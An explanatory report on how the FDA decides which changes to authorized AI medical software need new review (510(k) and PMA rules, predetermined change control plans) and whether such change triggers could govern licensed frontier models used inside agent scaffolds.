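# Medical device rules for changes to approved AI software, and whether they could license agent scaffolds

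## Medical device approval, frontier models and agent scaffolds

In the United States, a company generally needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a medical device that carries more than low risk. FDA reviewers examine the device as submitted and, if satisfied, grant permission to sell it, called marketing authorization. This works well enough for a hip implant, because the implant on sale five years later is much the same as the one they reviewed. But software makers fix faults, add features and retrain their models, so the program on sale may eventually differ a good deal from the one the FDA reviewed. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) attributes this problem to the regulatory scheme's assumption that a device will stay largely unchanged in use after the FDA evaluates it.

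A licensing system for software therefore needs a rule for which changes the existing authorization still covers and which require a new review. Such a rule is a change trigger. The authorized baseline is the version that reviewers examined and against which they compare later versions. The FDA has had to write change triggers for medical software. People who propose to license the most capable AI models would have to write them too, with the added difficulty that other people build software around such a model after the review, and that software changes what the model can do.

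### When software counts as a medical device

The FDA regulates a software function only if it meets the legal definition of a device, which depends on the function's purpose. Software as a medical device is software that serves a medical purpose without being part of a hardware device. A program that runs on an ordinary computer and looks for blood clots in chest scans qualifies, while the code inside an infusion pump is part of the pump. The 21st Century Cures Act, as the Congressional Research Service explains, removed several functions from the device definition, including administrative support for health care facilities, electronic patient records and the encouragement of a healthy lifestyle when unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. It also removed some software that advises clinicians, provided that, among other conditions, the clinician can independently review the basis for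 the advice. One program can therefore be a device while another with nearly the same code is not. A heart-rate app sold to encourage exercise would generally not be a device, but the same app would be one if the company sold it to detect an irregular heartbeat.

A device's intended use, the purpose its manufacturer claims for it, determines how the FDA evaluates the device as well as whether the agency has jurisdiction. The statute requires the FDA to judge safety and effectiveness for the people for whom the manufacturer intends the device and under the conditions of use in its labeling, and to weigh the probable benefit of that use against the probable risk. The FDA therefore judges whether a device is safe for a particular use, not whether it is safe in general. Its clearance letters also tie their findings to a use. In August 2025, for example, the FDA (2025) wrote to Comerge, a company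 in Zurich, that it had found the company's product T1D1 equivalent to one already on the market. The letter tied that finding to the product's indications for use, meaning the condition and the patients for which Comerge offers it.

Indications and intended use are closely related but distinct. Under the FDA's guidance on reviewing such submissions, a new disease or patient population does not necessarily create a new intended use. The intended use is new when the difference may affect safety or effectiveness and comparison with an older device cannot settle whether it does. Deciding what an authorization covers is therefore partly a judgment about evidence, not only about wording.

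### The 510(k), De Novo and PMA pathways

US law sorts devices into three classes by risk. Class I devices need only general controls, such as registering with the agency and reporting adverse events. Class II devices also need special controls, which are requirements for one type of device. Class III is for devices that neither set of controls can make reasonably safe and effective, and that either support life, matter greatly in preventing harm to health, or pose a potential unreasonable risk of illness or injury. A device of a new type goes into Class III automatically, whatever its actual risk. Two of the pathways are therefore ways of showing that a device does not belong there.

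Most moderate-risk devices take the 510(k) pathway, named after a section of the statute. The manufacturer picks a device already legally on sale, called the predicate, and argues that the new device is substantially equivalent to it. Suppose one company already sells a program that flags possible bleeding on head scans, and a second company has written its own. The second company must first show that the two programs have the same intended use. It must then show either that they have the same technological characteristics, or that the differences raise no different questions of safety and effectiveness and the new program is as safe and effective as the old one. The more the programs differ in ways that affect safety or effectiveness, the more evidence the second company needs. A close copy may need little more than a comparison of specifications, while a program that works differently will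 need performance data, sometimes from patients.

The FDA says explicitly that this standard is comparative. Its reviewers rely in part on the agency's earlier finding that the predicate was reasonably safe and effective, and the predicate may itself have reached the market by comparison with an older device.

A manufacturer can make a De Novo request for a low- or moderate-risk device that has no predicate. According to the FDA's instructions for applicants, *De Novo Classification Request*, the request must explain why general controls, or general and special controls together, give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness for the intended use. The probable benefits must also outweigh the probable risks. The agency aims to decide within 150 review days, not counting time spent waiting for more information from the applicant. When it grants a request, it creates a new device type,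 and later applicants can cite the device as a predicate. If it declines the request, the device stays in Class III.

Premarket approval (PMA) is the pathway for Class III devices. The applicant has to demonstrate safety and effectiveness without relying on a comparison with another product, which in practice requires clinical evidence. Few AI devices take this pathway. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a guide by a consultancy for drug and device companies, reports that 96.7 percent of AI devices authorized through 2023 went through 510(k), 2.9 percent through De Novo and 0.4 percent through PMA. So when people call an AI program FDA-approved, the agency has nearly always found it comparable to an earlier device.

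The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries in its September 4, 2026 update, with the latest decision dated June 29, IntuitionLabs reports. About three quarters of the entries from 2026 are in radiology. The total is approximate because the FDA finds entries by looking for AI-related terms in its public summaries, warns that the list is not comprehensive, and adds older devices after the fact. MedTech Dive, a trade publication, used the March update to put the number authorized in 2025 at 331, and by September the list showed 335 for that year. None of the 1,614 devices uses generative AI or a large language model, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. The FDA's long experience with AI is almost entirely with narrower programs, most commonly ones that read images.

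For a typical AI device, the authorized baseline seems to be a record of how well the program did its task in testing, and whether patients fared better is mostly unknown. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched a trial registry and the published literature for every AI device authorized up to December 5, 2025. He linked 34 of them to registered prospective trials, and only three to an evaluation of outcomes such as deaths or hospital readmissions. The search would miss unpublished tests, and a program can read scans accurately even if no one followed the patients afterwards.

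### Locked and adaptive algorithms

AI programs can stop working well even when nobody changes them. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (González, Fuchs and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a program that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lung, on CT scans. Its developers collect scans, have experts mark the clots, and train a model on part of the collection. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output for each input. The developers test the model, a regulator authorizes it, and hospitals install it.

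When a hospital buys a new scanner, changes the software that turns raw scanner data into images, or begins to see different patients, the new scans no longer resemble the ones the model learned from, and it makes more mistakes. A locked algorithm has fixed weights, so it gives the same result for the same scan every time and doesn't adapt to the new scans until the manufacturer issues another version. An adaptive algorithm keeps learning from new cases after its release. Many arrangements fall in between. For instance, a manufacturer may retrain the model on recent scans every few months, test it and send it out to hospitals, so that each release is locked but the product keeps changing.

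Retraining can repair the embolism program, but it can also damage it. If the developers continue training only on the new scans, the model may adapt to them so strongly that it loses what it learned from the old ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. It might then do better at the hospital with the new scanner and worse at every hospital that kept the old one. González and colleagues describe remedies that include mixing some of the earlier scans into each new round of training.

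The retrained program has the same screens, name and intended use as before. Only the weights differ, but they determine whether it finds the clot, so a regulator who checked only the label would miss the change. Until recently, American manufacturers generally had to seek authorization again for such updates. González and colleagues blame the cost and delay of this process for how rarely manufacturers updated their devices, citing a finding that only 2 percent of authorized AI devices reported an update with new data. Since 2022, a statute has allowed the FDA to approve some planned changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan.

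### The same model with and without a scaffold

Large general-purpose models, called foundation models, reverse the embolism case, because their weights can stay the same while nearly everything else changes. FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a paper for one of the agency's advisory committees, describes how companies use them. The developer typically does not make the model for any single product, and generally does not intend it as a medical device. Other companies adapt it. One might build a program that identifies tumor tissue on a biopsy image, and another might use the same model for a chatbot that discusses the image with a patient.

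A frontier model is one of the most capable foundation models of its time. Suppose a government licenses frontier models and has reviewed and permitted one, which makes it a sanctioned model. An analyst at a retail company asks this model why sales fell in March. The model receives the question as text and returns a few paragraphs of text. It has no access to the company's records, so it lists the usual reasons why sales fall.

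Now a programmer at the company writes a scaffold (also called a harness), the software around a model that prompts it, stores its memory, runs it in loops and passes its outputs to tools. The programmer connects the scaffold to a code interpreter, a program that runs whatever code it receives. This connection, called a tool integration, lets the model act through other software. When the analyst asks the same question, the scaffold adds instructions telling the model which file holds the sales records and that it may write code to read them. The model writes a few lines of code, which are only text until the scaffold has the interpreter run them. The scaffold then adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. The model finds that the dates are in two formats, writes a correction and gets a new result, and the loop continues, perhaps sixty times. Along the way the scaffold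 saves notes to a file and gives them back to the model the next morning, which provides a kind of memory.

By then the analyst has an agent, a system that works through a task in many steps and acts on other software as it goes. The programmer is a downstream builder, someone who builds a product around a model made by someone else. If the programmer adds a connection to the company's payment system, the agent can also issue refunds. At every turn of the loop, though, the model takes in text and produces text, just as it did when it answered the first question, and its weights are exactly the same.

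A license attached to a training run, the long computation that produces the weights, cannot reflect any of this, because the run was over before the programmer began. A license attached to the weights cannot reflect it either, because the weights are the same whether the model is chatting or paying out refunds. An inspector could confirm only that the file on the company's servers matches the one the government reviewed. Reviewers could partly address this by testing the model inside good scaffolds before permitting it, but their results would cover only the scaffolds and tools they had at the time. How much later scaffolds and tools add to a fixed model is an empirical question.

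The FDA, by contrast, reviews finished products, so if a company sells a diagnostic agent, the scaffold is part of the device. In August 2026 the agency published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the paper covers changes to the underlying model, the prompts, the document retrieval methods, the guardrails that block unwanted outputs, and the "orchestration logic", which is close to what developers mean by a scaffold. According to *FDA In Flux* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Mintz, the agency is also considering extra tests for agentic systems, which the newsletter describes as systems that plan multistep tasks on their own and carry them out with external tools.

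So the device rules at least deal with the right kind of object. But rules that sort changes to approved medical software may not be able to sort changes to what people build around a sanctioned model, because device law relies heavily on intended use, which a general-purpose model hardly has. The FDA has already run into this problem with medical products. It wrote in 2024 that when the limits of a device's output are uncertain, it becomes difficult to confirm the bounds of the device's intended use and to classify it by risk. Medical software and scaffolds also differ in who makes the change. The company that retrains an embolism program usually holds the authorization for it and answers to the agency. The programmer at the retail company never applied for anything, and the developer of the model may not know that the scaffold exists.

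## Which software changes need a new FDA review

A manufacturer that wants to change an authorized device must work out whether the FDA has to review the change first, unless a predetermined change control plan covers it. The answer depends on how the device reached the market. The 510(k) rule also covers later changes to devices that came through De Novo, so it applies to nearly every AI device on sale.

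### The 510(k) test

A federal regulation, 21 CFR 807.81(a)(3), requires a manufacturer to submit a new 510(k) for a change to a device it already sells if the change "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device" or is a "major change or modification in the intended use". The manufacturer cannot legally distribute the changed version until the FDA clears it.

A company probably needs a new 510(k) even if it rewrites its software to significantly improve patients' outcomes, because the rule covers beneficial effects as well as harmful ones. According to FDA's *Is a new 510(k) required for a modification to the device?*, manufacturers cannot amend or supplement an existing 510(k) and have to file a new one. A simpler version, the Special 510(k), may be enough if the change doesn't affect the intended use or the fundamental technology. Reviewers can then clear the device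 based on summaries from the manufacturer's own design records.

The regulation defines neither "significantly" nor "major", and the FDA has long acknowledged that it and manufacturers sometimes interpret these words differently. It issued guidance on them in 1997 and a draft update in 2011. The draft drew so much opposition that Congress ordered the agency to withdraw it and start over, according to *Food, Drug and Device Law Alert*, a newsletter from the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. In October 2017 the FDA published two final guidance documents, a general one and *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017). Together they give the agency's official but nonbinding interpretation of the rule.

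The FDA has not changed its software guidance since October 2017. It still listed that version as final in June 2026, and *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, the agency's list of device guidances it planned to work on through September, does not include a revision. Companies that retrain neural networks are therefore following guidance that predates most of today's AI devices.

### The software flowchart

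The manufacturer first identifies the authorized baseline to compare the change against. This is normally the device in its most recently cleared 510(k), not necessarily the version it shipped last. It then works through up to four questions about the change, stopping when one leads to an outcome of either "new 510(k)" or "document". "Document" means that the manufacturer probably needs no submission but should keep a written record of its reasoning.

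**Question 1** asks whether the manufacturer made the change solely to strengthen cybersecurity, without affecting the software or device in any other way. If so, the manufacturer documents the change. The FDA expects the manufacturer to have checked for other effects by analysis or testing. If there are any, the manufacturer moves on to the remaining questions.

**Question 2** is whether the change only returns the device to the specification of the most recently cleared version. The specification is the written account of what the software should do. Two of the FDA's examples involve almost the same fault, in which a laboratory analyzer merges new records with old ones once a database table fills up. In the first, a programmer coded a sound requirement wrongly, so the repair restores the specification and the manufacturer documents the repair. In the second, the requirement itself was badly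 worded. The manufacturer has to rewrite it and add a separate database, so the change goes on to question 3.

**Question 3** is about risk and has two parts. The first is whether the change introduces or alters a risk that could result in significant harm and that the cleared device doesn't already control effectively. Significant harm means death, permanent impairment, or an injury that needs professional medical treatment. In one FDA example, a manufacturer adds a third computed measure to a brain-activity monitor that was cleared with two. An error in the new measure could lead a physician to a wrong diagnosis, and nothing in the cleared device guards against that error, so the manufacturer needs a new 510(k).

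Engineers usually define risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. For software, that probability is often unavailable. A worn bearing fails at a measurable rate, but a bug causes the same failure whenever the conditions for it arise, and traditional statistical methods can't estimate how often that will happen. When a manufacturer can't estimate the overall probability of harm, the FDA recommends judging the risk by severity alone. It also recommends scoring the risk as it stands before any protective measures. Both recommendations make a software change more likely to reach the threshold for a new review.

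The second part of question 3 concerns those protective measures, called risk controls. A manufacturer probably needs a new 510(k) if a change creates or alters a control needed to prevent significant harm, but probably not if the change only adds a backup to a control that already works. For example, a surgical robot might halt when its position sensors disagree by more than a set amount. If the manufacturer raises the amount of movement the robot tolerates before halting, it needs a new 510(k), even if its own analysis found the wider limit safe. If it keeps the limit and calculates the movement more accurately to avoid false alarms, the change doesn't require a new 510(k) under this question.

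**Question 4** is whether the change could significantly affect clinical functionality, or the performance specifications directly tied to the intended use. In one FDA example, a manufacturer makes a laboratory analyzer 20 percent faster by shortening the chemical reaction, and needs a new 510(k) because the reaction produces the test result. In another, a manufacturer gains 5 percent by moving samples to the instrument faster, and does not need one.

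A change that gets through all four questions still needs to be checked against a list of common change types, such as a move to a new operating system or programming language. The most important entry for AI is "core algorithm" changes. The FDA warns that a complete rewrite of the algorithm may need a new 510(k) even when the performance claims and risks stay the same, because the rewrite may affect performance indirectly.

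### Four changes to one program

Suppose the embolism program described earlier has FDA clearance for use in adults. The manufacturer now wants to make four changes.

The security patch closes a hole that an intruder could use to reach the hospital's network. The manufacturer analyzes the patch, finds that it affects nothing else, and stops at question 1. If the patch also delayed the program's alerts, the manufacturer would have to continue, because finding a clot late can harm a patient.

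The bug fix repairs a feature that retrieves a patient's earlier scans for comparison. The program sends the hospital's archive a badly formed request, so the scans never arrive. The fix only restores the correct request, which is already in the specification. The manufacturer therefore answers yes to question 2 and documents the fix, as in a very similar FDA example about an image archive.

The retrained model is a harder case. Its manufacturer has added scans from a new type of scanner and trained the weights again. The manufacturer can't stop at question 1 but might try to stop at question 2. If the program's accuracy fell when hospitals bought the new scanners, the manufacturer could argue that retraining restores the cleared performance. This argument probably fails, because even for such repairs the FDA wants manufacturers to assess the overall effect on risk and performance, and new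 weights can change the result for any scan, including those from the old scanners.

On question 3, retraining may introduce new causes of missed clots, which can be fatal. The manufacturer could argue that the cleared device already controls that risk because a radiologist reads every scan. The answer to question 4 is less debatable. The guidance has no example of a retrained model, but it has one of a manufacturer that improves an algorithm for detecting dangerous heart rhythms in intensive care. The change affects sensitivity (the share of real cases the program catches) and specificity (the share of healthy cases it correctly leaves unflagged), so the manufacturer submits a new 510(k). Retraining a clot detector normally changes both measures too.

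Finally, the manufacturer wants to offer the program for children, possibly without changing any code. The software flowchart doesn't cover changes in indications or intended use, so the manufacturer has to use the general guidance, FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change*. The FDA lists a new patient population among the changes that may need a new 510(k). That seems right here, because a program trained on adults may do badly on smaller lungs.

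If the manufacturer plans all four changes for one release, it has to assess each change separately and then all four together. It can release the patch and the bug fix immediately if they work independently of the other two changes. The new 510(k) should still mention any earlier change of a kind that the first 510(k) would have described.

### How the FDA interprets "could"

The word "could" in the rule, taken literally, covers almost every software change. Programmers often break one function while repairing another, so a manufacturer can rarely prove in advance that a change will have no significant effect. But if the rule covered only effects found in testing, a company could avoid review by running tests unlikely to find any.

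Manufacturers follow the steps of an FDA flowchart in order to decide whether a software change needs a new 510(k). If the manufacturer intends the change to significantly affect safety or effectiveness, it must submit one and can skip the remaining steps. Otherwise it assesses the risks, including unintended ones, such as an operating system upgrade that disrupts the software controlling a sensor. If it concludes that the change could have a significant effect, it must submit a new 510(k), even if every later test goes well. If it concludes that the change could not, it must confirm this with routine testing and go through the flowchart again if a result is unexpected.

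So "could" covers the effects a competent engineer would foresee, not every conceivable effect. This is reasonable for conventional software, because an engineer who knows how a program is built can often tell which parts a change will affect. The FDA notes that side effects are less likely in code made of separate modules with clear boundaries.

It works less well for a retrained model. The weights of a neural network have no such boundaries, and nobody can tell by inspecting the new weights which scans the program will now read differently. The manufacturer has to test the model to find out, but the FDA does not let good test results alone decide whether the change needs a new 510(k). A cautious company will conclude that nearly every retraining needs one. This would help explain why González and colleagues found so few reported updates with new data, though some companies may have had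 no reason to retrain.

A less cautious company could also argue that its change needs no new review, because the guidance does not specify how far sensitivity must move before the effect is significant. Two competent engineers could disagree about a shift of one percentage point. The FDA defends the open wording as "essential flexibility" that limits its oversight to the changes that need it. It encourages companies to bring doubtful cases to the office that cleared the device. That may help companies that want an answer, but it does not clarify the threshold for those that would rather not ask.

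### The ladder for PMA devices

The threshold is lower for the highest-risk devices. In FDA's *Draft Guidance* (2024), a webinar on change control plans, agency staff said the PMA rule covers changes that "affect" safety and effectiveness, without the word "significantly", so a small effect is enough. To keep this manageable, Congress and the FDA created several kinds of submission, most of them set out in 21 CFR 814.39. The table lists them from most to least scrutiny, following FDA's *PMA Supplements and Amendments*.

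| Submission | Typical change | When the manufacturer may make the change |
|---|---|---|
| New PMA | A different patient population, or a new generation of the device | After approval of a complete new application |
| Panel-track supplement | A new indication, or a significant change in design or performance, that needs substantial clinical data | After a full review, sometimes with an outside advisory panel |
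| 180-day supplement | A significant change in software, components or design, usually with only preclinical testing | After an in-depth FDA review |
| Real-time supplement | A minor change in software, design or labeling | After the FDA and the manufacturer review it together in a meeting or similar forum |
| Special supplement | A labeling or manufacturing change that improves safety, such as a stronger warning | Once the FDA confirms that the change qualifies, before it approves the supplement |
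| 30-day notice | A change in manufacturing methods that affects safety or effectiveness | 30 days after the FDA receives the notice, unless it finds the notice inadequate |
| Annual report | A change that does not affect safety or effectiveness | Immediately, with a report to the FDA afterwards |
| Document to file | A trivial change, such as clearer wording in an internal procedure | Immediately, with a note in the company's records |

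The manufacturer must wait for approval if a change requires a real-time supplement or any higher category of submission. For lower categories, it may make the change while the FDA is still reviewing it, or before the FDA knows about it. If the FDA finds a 30-day notice inadequate, it can convert the notice into a supplement with a 135-day review, provided the notice contained the right data.

The type of submission a change requires depends mainly on what evidence the manufacturer needs to show that the changed device is safe and effective, according to FDA's *Modifications to Devices Subject to Premarket Approval (PMA)* (2008). Companies asked for a detailed flowchart showing the right submission for any change, but FDA declined because it considered Class III devices too complex and varied. It also gave examples of terms such as "significant change" instead of defining them in detail.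 Manufacturers of the riskiest devices therefore have more types of submission to choose from than 510(k) manufacturers, but less guidance on which to use.

If the embolism program had been approved through a PMA, its retrained model would probably need a 180-day supplement, or a panel-track supplement if the manufacturer needed substantial clinical data to show its safety. Extending the program to children would need a panel-track supplement or a new PMA. The manufacturer could not use a 30-day notice for either change, since the FDA does not accept one for a change in design or performance specifications.

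### Who decides, and how the FDA checks

The manufacturer makes the first decision under both systems. Policy & Medicine's *FDA Annual Reports for Approved Premarket Approval Applications* (2014), a summary of agency guidance, describes the PMA holder as primarily responsible for judging whether a change needs a supplement. A 510(k) manufacturer that reaches "document" in the flowchart files its analysis and can release the new version without notifying the FDA or getting its agreement first.

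A manufacturer that concludes a change needs no new FDA review must still follow the FDA's quality rules. Since February 2, 2026, those rules have been the Quality Management System Regulation, which replaced the older rules that the FDA's change guidances still cite. The new regulation incorporates ISO 13485, an international standard for how device companies run their operations. The company must determine how much a design change matters for the device's function, performance, usability, safety, intended use and applicable legal requirements. Before implementing the change, it must review and approve it, verify that the result meets its specification and, where appropriate, validate that the device still serves its users' needs. It must also consider the change's effect on devices it has already delivered, update its risk analysis where necessary, and keep records of these steps.

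The older rules imposed much the same duties, and the FDA applied them to every software change, whether the manufacturer called it a patch, a bug fix or a tweak. The agency considers compliance with the quality rules enough to reasonably assure the safety and effectiveness of many changed devices without a new 510(k). Self-assessment therefore depends on a working quality system. A company without one might not notice that its bug fix had altered a risk control.

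FDA investigators can demand the records during an inspection. If they conclude that a change needed a new 510(k), the company has been selling the changed version illegally, and the agency can send a warning letter or press for a recall. This threat gives companies a reason to take the analysis seriously. But the company deciding whether to submit would also have to pay for the submission and wait for the result, and it writes the records that investigators read.

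Manufacturers of PMA devices must file yearly reports as a condition of continued approval, and eCFR's *§ 814.84 Reports* requires those reports to identify changes to the device. Manufacturers of 510(k) devices don't have to file yearly reports, so if one wrongly decides that a retrained model needs no submission, the FDA may not find out until an investigator asks for the file, the company submits its next 510(k), or someone reports that the program has missed a clot.

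## Plans that get future changes approved in advance

A manufacturer that retrains its program every year would probably have to file a new 510(k) every year under the ordinary rule. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets it seek approval for those changes in advance. The plan lists the changes the manufacturer intends to make and how it will test each one, and the manufacturer submits it with the device. If the FDA authorizes both, the manufacturer can make those changes without another submission, as long as it follows the plan.

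The manufacturer still has to do the testing. One goal of the FDA's nonbinding guidance on plans for AI devices, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), is that the manufacturer will generate the same information it would otherwise have submitted and keep it in its own records. The FDA therefore reviews the design of the tests before the manufacturer makes the change. It will usually see the results only if it inspects the company or receives a later submission.

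A plan also makes the threshold clearer, because the manufacturer and the FDA settle in advance how large a fall in sensitivity is acceptable.

### From a discussion paper to a statute

The FDA introduced the idea in an April 2019 discussion paper on AI software, which included 18 questions for the public. The agency authorized the first plans in 2020. On December 29, 2022, Congress gave the plans an explicit legal basis by adding section 515C to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act.

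Under Section 515C (*§ 360e–4* of the U.S. Code), a change to a device with a PMA or 510(k) needs no new submission if it is consistent with a plan that the FDA has approved or cleared. For a 510(k) device, the FDA may clear a plan only if the device is safe and effective without the planned changes and would remain substantially equivalent to its predicate. A company therefore can't get a weak product onto the market by promising to improve it later. The FDA may also require the plan to include labeling, performance requirements, and a duty to notify if the changed device does not work as intended.

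In FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar, FDA staff pointed out that the section applies to every kind of device and stressed that plans are optional. The section does not mention the De Novo pathway, so the agency relies on its De Novo authority for devices that use that pathway. It expects to write special controls for these devices, which may include requirements for the plan.

The FDA published draft guidance for AI devices in April 2023 and the final version in December 2024. The draft covered only machine learning, in which a program learns from data, while the final version covers AI in general. Baumhardt (2025) found in *Small Change* that the two versions otherwise differ little in the changes they permit and the parts they require in a plan. The final version also added a section on version control, as Al-Faruque (2024) noted in *Final FDA guidance on PCCP includes clarification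 on version control*.

The agency reissued the guidance in August 2025 (on the 18th, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens), apparently without changing how plans work. The web page for FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) identifies no changes from the December version and describes the same three parts of a plan. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) lists contents that also match that version, including the flowchart and the example scenarios.

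### The three parts of a plan

The Description of Modifications lists the planned changes. For each, the manufacturer gives its reasons and specifies how the device will perform afterwards. The FDA recommends listing only a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test. The maker of the embolism program might write that it will retrain the weights on scans from the scanner models it already supports, to raise sensitivity while keeping specificity above a stated level. "We will improve the model with new data" would be too vague. The manufacturer should also say how often it expects to release updates, which could range from once a year or less to continuously.

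The Modification Protocol describes how the manufacturer will develop, test and release each change. It has four components. The first is data management, where the embolism company would explain which hospitals will supply new scans, which scans it will exclude, and how it will decide whether a scan really shows a clot. This method is called the reference standard. If a panel of radiologists decides, the FDA wants to know how many there are, how qualified they are and how they resolve disagreements.

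The company must also keep its test scans away from the people developing the model, and should generally collect them at different hospitals from the training scans. If the company reuses the same test scans for several updates, developers gradually learn which scans the model gets wrong and can adjust it to pass. The protocol should explain how the company will prevent this.

The re-training component lists which parts of the model may change and what will trigger a new round of training. Training could start after a certain amount of new data arrives, on a set date, or when there is evidence that incoming scans have drifted from the old ones. The company must also justify each change it wants to make to the network's architecture, such as adding layers.

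The performance evaluation component sets out the study design, measures, statistical tests and acceptance criteria, which are the results a changed device must achieve before release. The manufacturer has to test the whole device, including any aspects of performance that the change could affect unintentionally. It compares the new version with both the original and the most recent previous version. According to the FDA, more comprehensive testing could support a broader set of changes.

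Finally, the update procedures cover how the new version will reach users, how users will learn what changed, and how the manufacturer will monitor the device afterwards. The agency suggests several questions to answer. Can hospitals decline an update? Can the manufacturer return devices to the previous version if something goes wrong? If it can rerun old patient data through the new model, will it do so and tell patients about results that differ?

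The remaining part of the plan, the Impact Assessment, covers benefits and risks. For each change, the manufacturer compares the original device with a version that has only that change. It explains how the tests in the protocol address the risks it found. It then considers how the changes affect one another and what effect they have together.

These interactions can matter a good deal. Suppose the embolism company plans to retrain its model to raise fewer false alarms, and also to accept scans from a cheaper scanner that produces noisier images. Each change might be harmless by itself, but together they could make the model treat faint clots in noisy images as noise. The company writes its assessment before either change exists, so it can only predict such problems and must rely on the protocol's tests to catch the ones it failed to predict.

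The manufacturer can connect the changes to their tests in a traceability table, with a row for each planned change and a column for each of the protocol's four components. Each cell gives the method and where the plan describes it. In the FDA's sample table, three changes share one update procedure, but each has its own re-training method and performance test. A blank cell would immediately show a reviewer that the manufacturer had not planned how to test a change.

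### What a plan may contain

A plan is for changes that would normally need a new submission. The FDA regards retraining as suitable for a plan when the new data come from the same population and are of the same type as before. A manufacturer may also plan to accept data from other makes or models of scanner, add a limited new input such as the patient's age, or support new compatible hardware, operating systems or cloud services. It may plan to improve the device for a particular group of patients within the population that the authorization already covers.

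Every planned change must keep the device within its intended use. Section 515C doesn't use that phrase, but a 510(k) device with a new intended use could not remain substantially equivalent to its predicate. The indications for use should generally stay the same too, because the FDA thinks it would struggle to judge most changes to them in advance. It allows for a few exceptions, such as listing one more piece of equipment that clinicians can use with the device.

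The guidance illustrates these limits with six hypothetical devices.

| Device | Change the plan covers | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care monitor that detects when a patient becomes unstable | Retraining that lowers the false-alarm rate without losing more than a set amount of sensitivity | A claim to predict instability before it begins |
| Program that analyzes photos of skin lesions | Two more smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's minimum specifications | A heat-sensing camera, or a version for patients to use themselves |
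| Program that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular condition, at particular sites | The same retraining, checked against a different reference standard from the planned one |
| Ultrasound program that highlights abnormalities in the shoulder | Retraining that raises both sensitivity and specificity | A claim of better performance in some of the children it already covers |
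| Program that flags misplaced feeding tubes on chest X-rays | Higher sensitivity, and support for more X-ray machines | Detection of a collapsed lung |
| Imaging system, sold with an imaging drug, that highlights possible cancer | Faster processing, with equivalent accuracy | A new patient population, or a new dose of the drug |

The intensive-care manufacturer retrained its model to improve sensitivity. Sensitivity stayed the same, but the company noticed that the new version could recognize instability before it began. It needs a new submission because it wants to advertise this ability, and its plan included no method for testing it. The FDA does not say whether the company could release the same model without advertising the ability. It presumably could if the model met every criterion in the plan, even though the model would still be able to predict instability.

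The feeding-tube manufacturer needs a new submission for its collapsed-lung detector, even though the detector is exactly as accurate as the feature already on the market, because a plan covers only particular changes to a particular function.

So of the four changes to the embolism program discussed earlier, only the retrained model belongs in a plan. The patch and the bug fix don't need one, and a plan can't extend a program cleared for adults to children. The FDA may accept a change in the plan for one device but reject the same change for a riskier one, and it thinks some changes may not suit any plan.

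### Automatic updates and updates for one site

The Description of Modifications must state whether software will implement each change automatically, as an adaptive algorithm does, or whether a person will take part. With a manual update, someone at the company can review the test results and decide not to release the new version.

The FDA is willing to consider automatic updates, but it promises less for them than for manual ones. It says they add complexity and that it will take its experience with such plans into account. It suggests that manufacturers limit what an automatic update can change, and encourages them to discuss the idea with the agency before submitting anything.

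The manufacturer must also state whether each change will go to every device or only to some. A global update gives all hospitals the same version. A local update adapts the device to one hospital, or even one patient, and the manufacturer has to explain in the plan which local conditions justify it. For example, the manufacturer of the ventilator program in the table retrains the model only for certain sites. After an update, the labeling must reflect the version each site uses.

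Local updates may fit a hospital's patients better, but they are harder to test. Suppose a hospital can supply only 50 test scans with clots, and the retrained model finds 45 of them. That is 90 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval, roughly the range of true values that fits the data, runs from about 79 to 96 percent. The manufacturer could hardly tell whether the model had become slightly worse. It would need to collect many more scans, or use evidence from other hospitals and argue that the evidence applies to this one.

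### One plan from start to finish

Suppose the embolism company submits its original 510(k) with a plan. In testing, the program finds 90 percent of clots on scans from the scanner models it supports. The company plans two changes, and summarizes its methods in a traceability table. (The numbers are invented, since the FDA's examples use letters in place of figures.)

| Planned change | Data management | Re-training | Performance evaluation | Update procedures |
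|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain on newer scans from supported scanners | Two radiologists mark each scan and a third settles disagreements; test scans come from separate hospitals | Once a year; only the weights change | 1,000 test scans with clots and 1,000 without | Manual release to all hospitals, with the new performance figures |
| Support another scanner model that meets the plan's image specifications | The same, with added scans from the new model | When enough scans are available; old and new scans mixed | The same numbers of scans for each group of scanners, old and new | The same, with an updated list of supported scanners |

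The acceptance criterion for sensitivity requires the lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval to be above 87 percent for each group of scanners. That is three points below the original 90 percent. Statisticians call this allowance a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss that the company and the FDA will treat as unimportant. The company measures it from the original version, so that sensitivity can't fall a further three points with each update. Specificity has a similar criterion.

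FDA reviewers may ask for revisions while they examine the plan. If they and the company can't resolve a problem, the company can withdraw the plan and still get the device authorized. In this example, the FDA clears both the device and the plan, and its letter identifies the plan by title and version number.

A year later, many hospitals have bought a new scanner that meets the plan's image specifications. The company collects scans from it, mixes them with older ones and retrains the model. The new version finds 920 of the 1,000 clots on scans from the original scanners, with a confidence interval of about 90 to 94 percent. It finds 910 of the 1,000 on scans from the new scanner, with an interval of about 89 to 93 percent. Both lower bounds are above 87 percent, and specificity also passes. The company files the results, updates the labeling and releases the new version without a submission.

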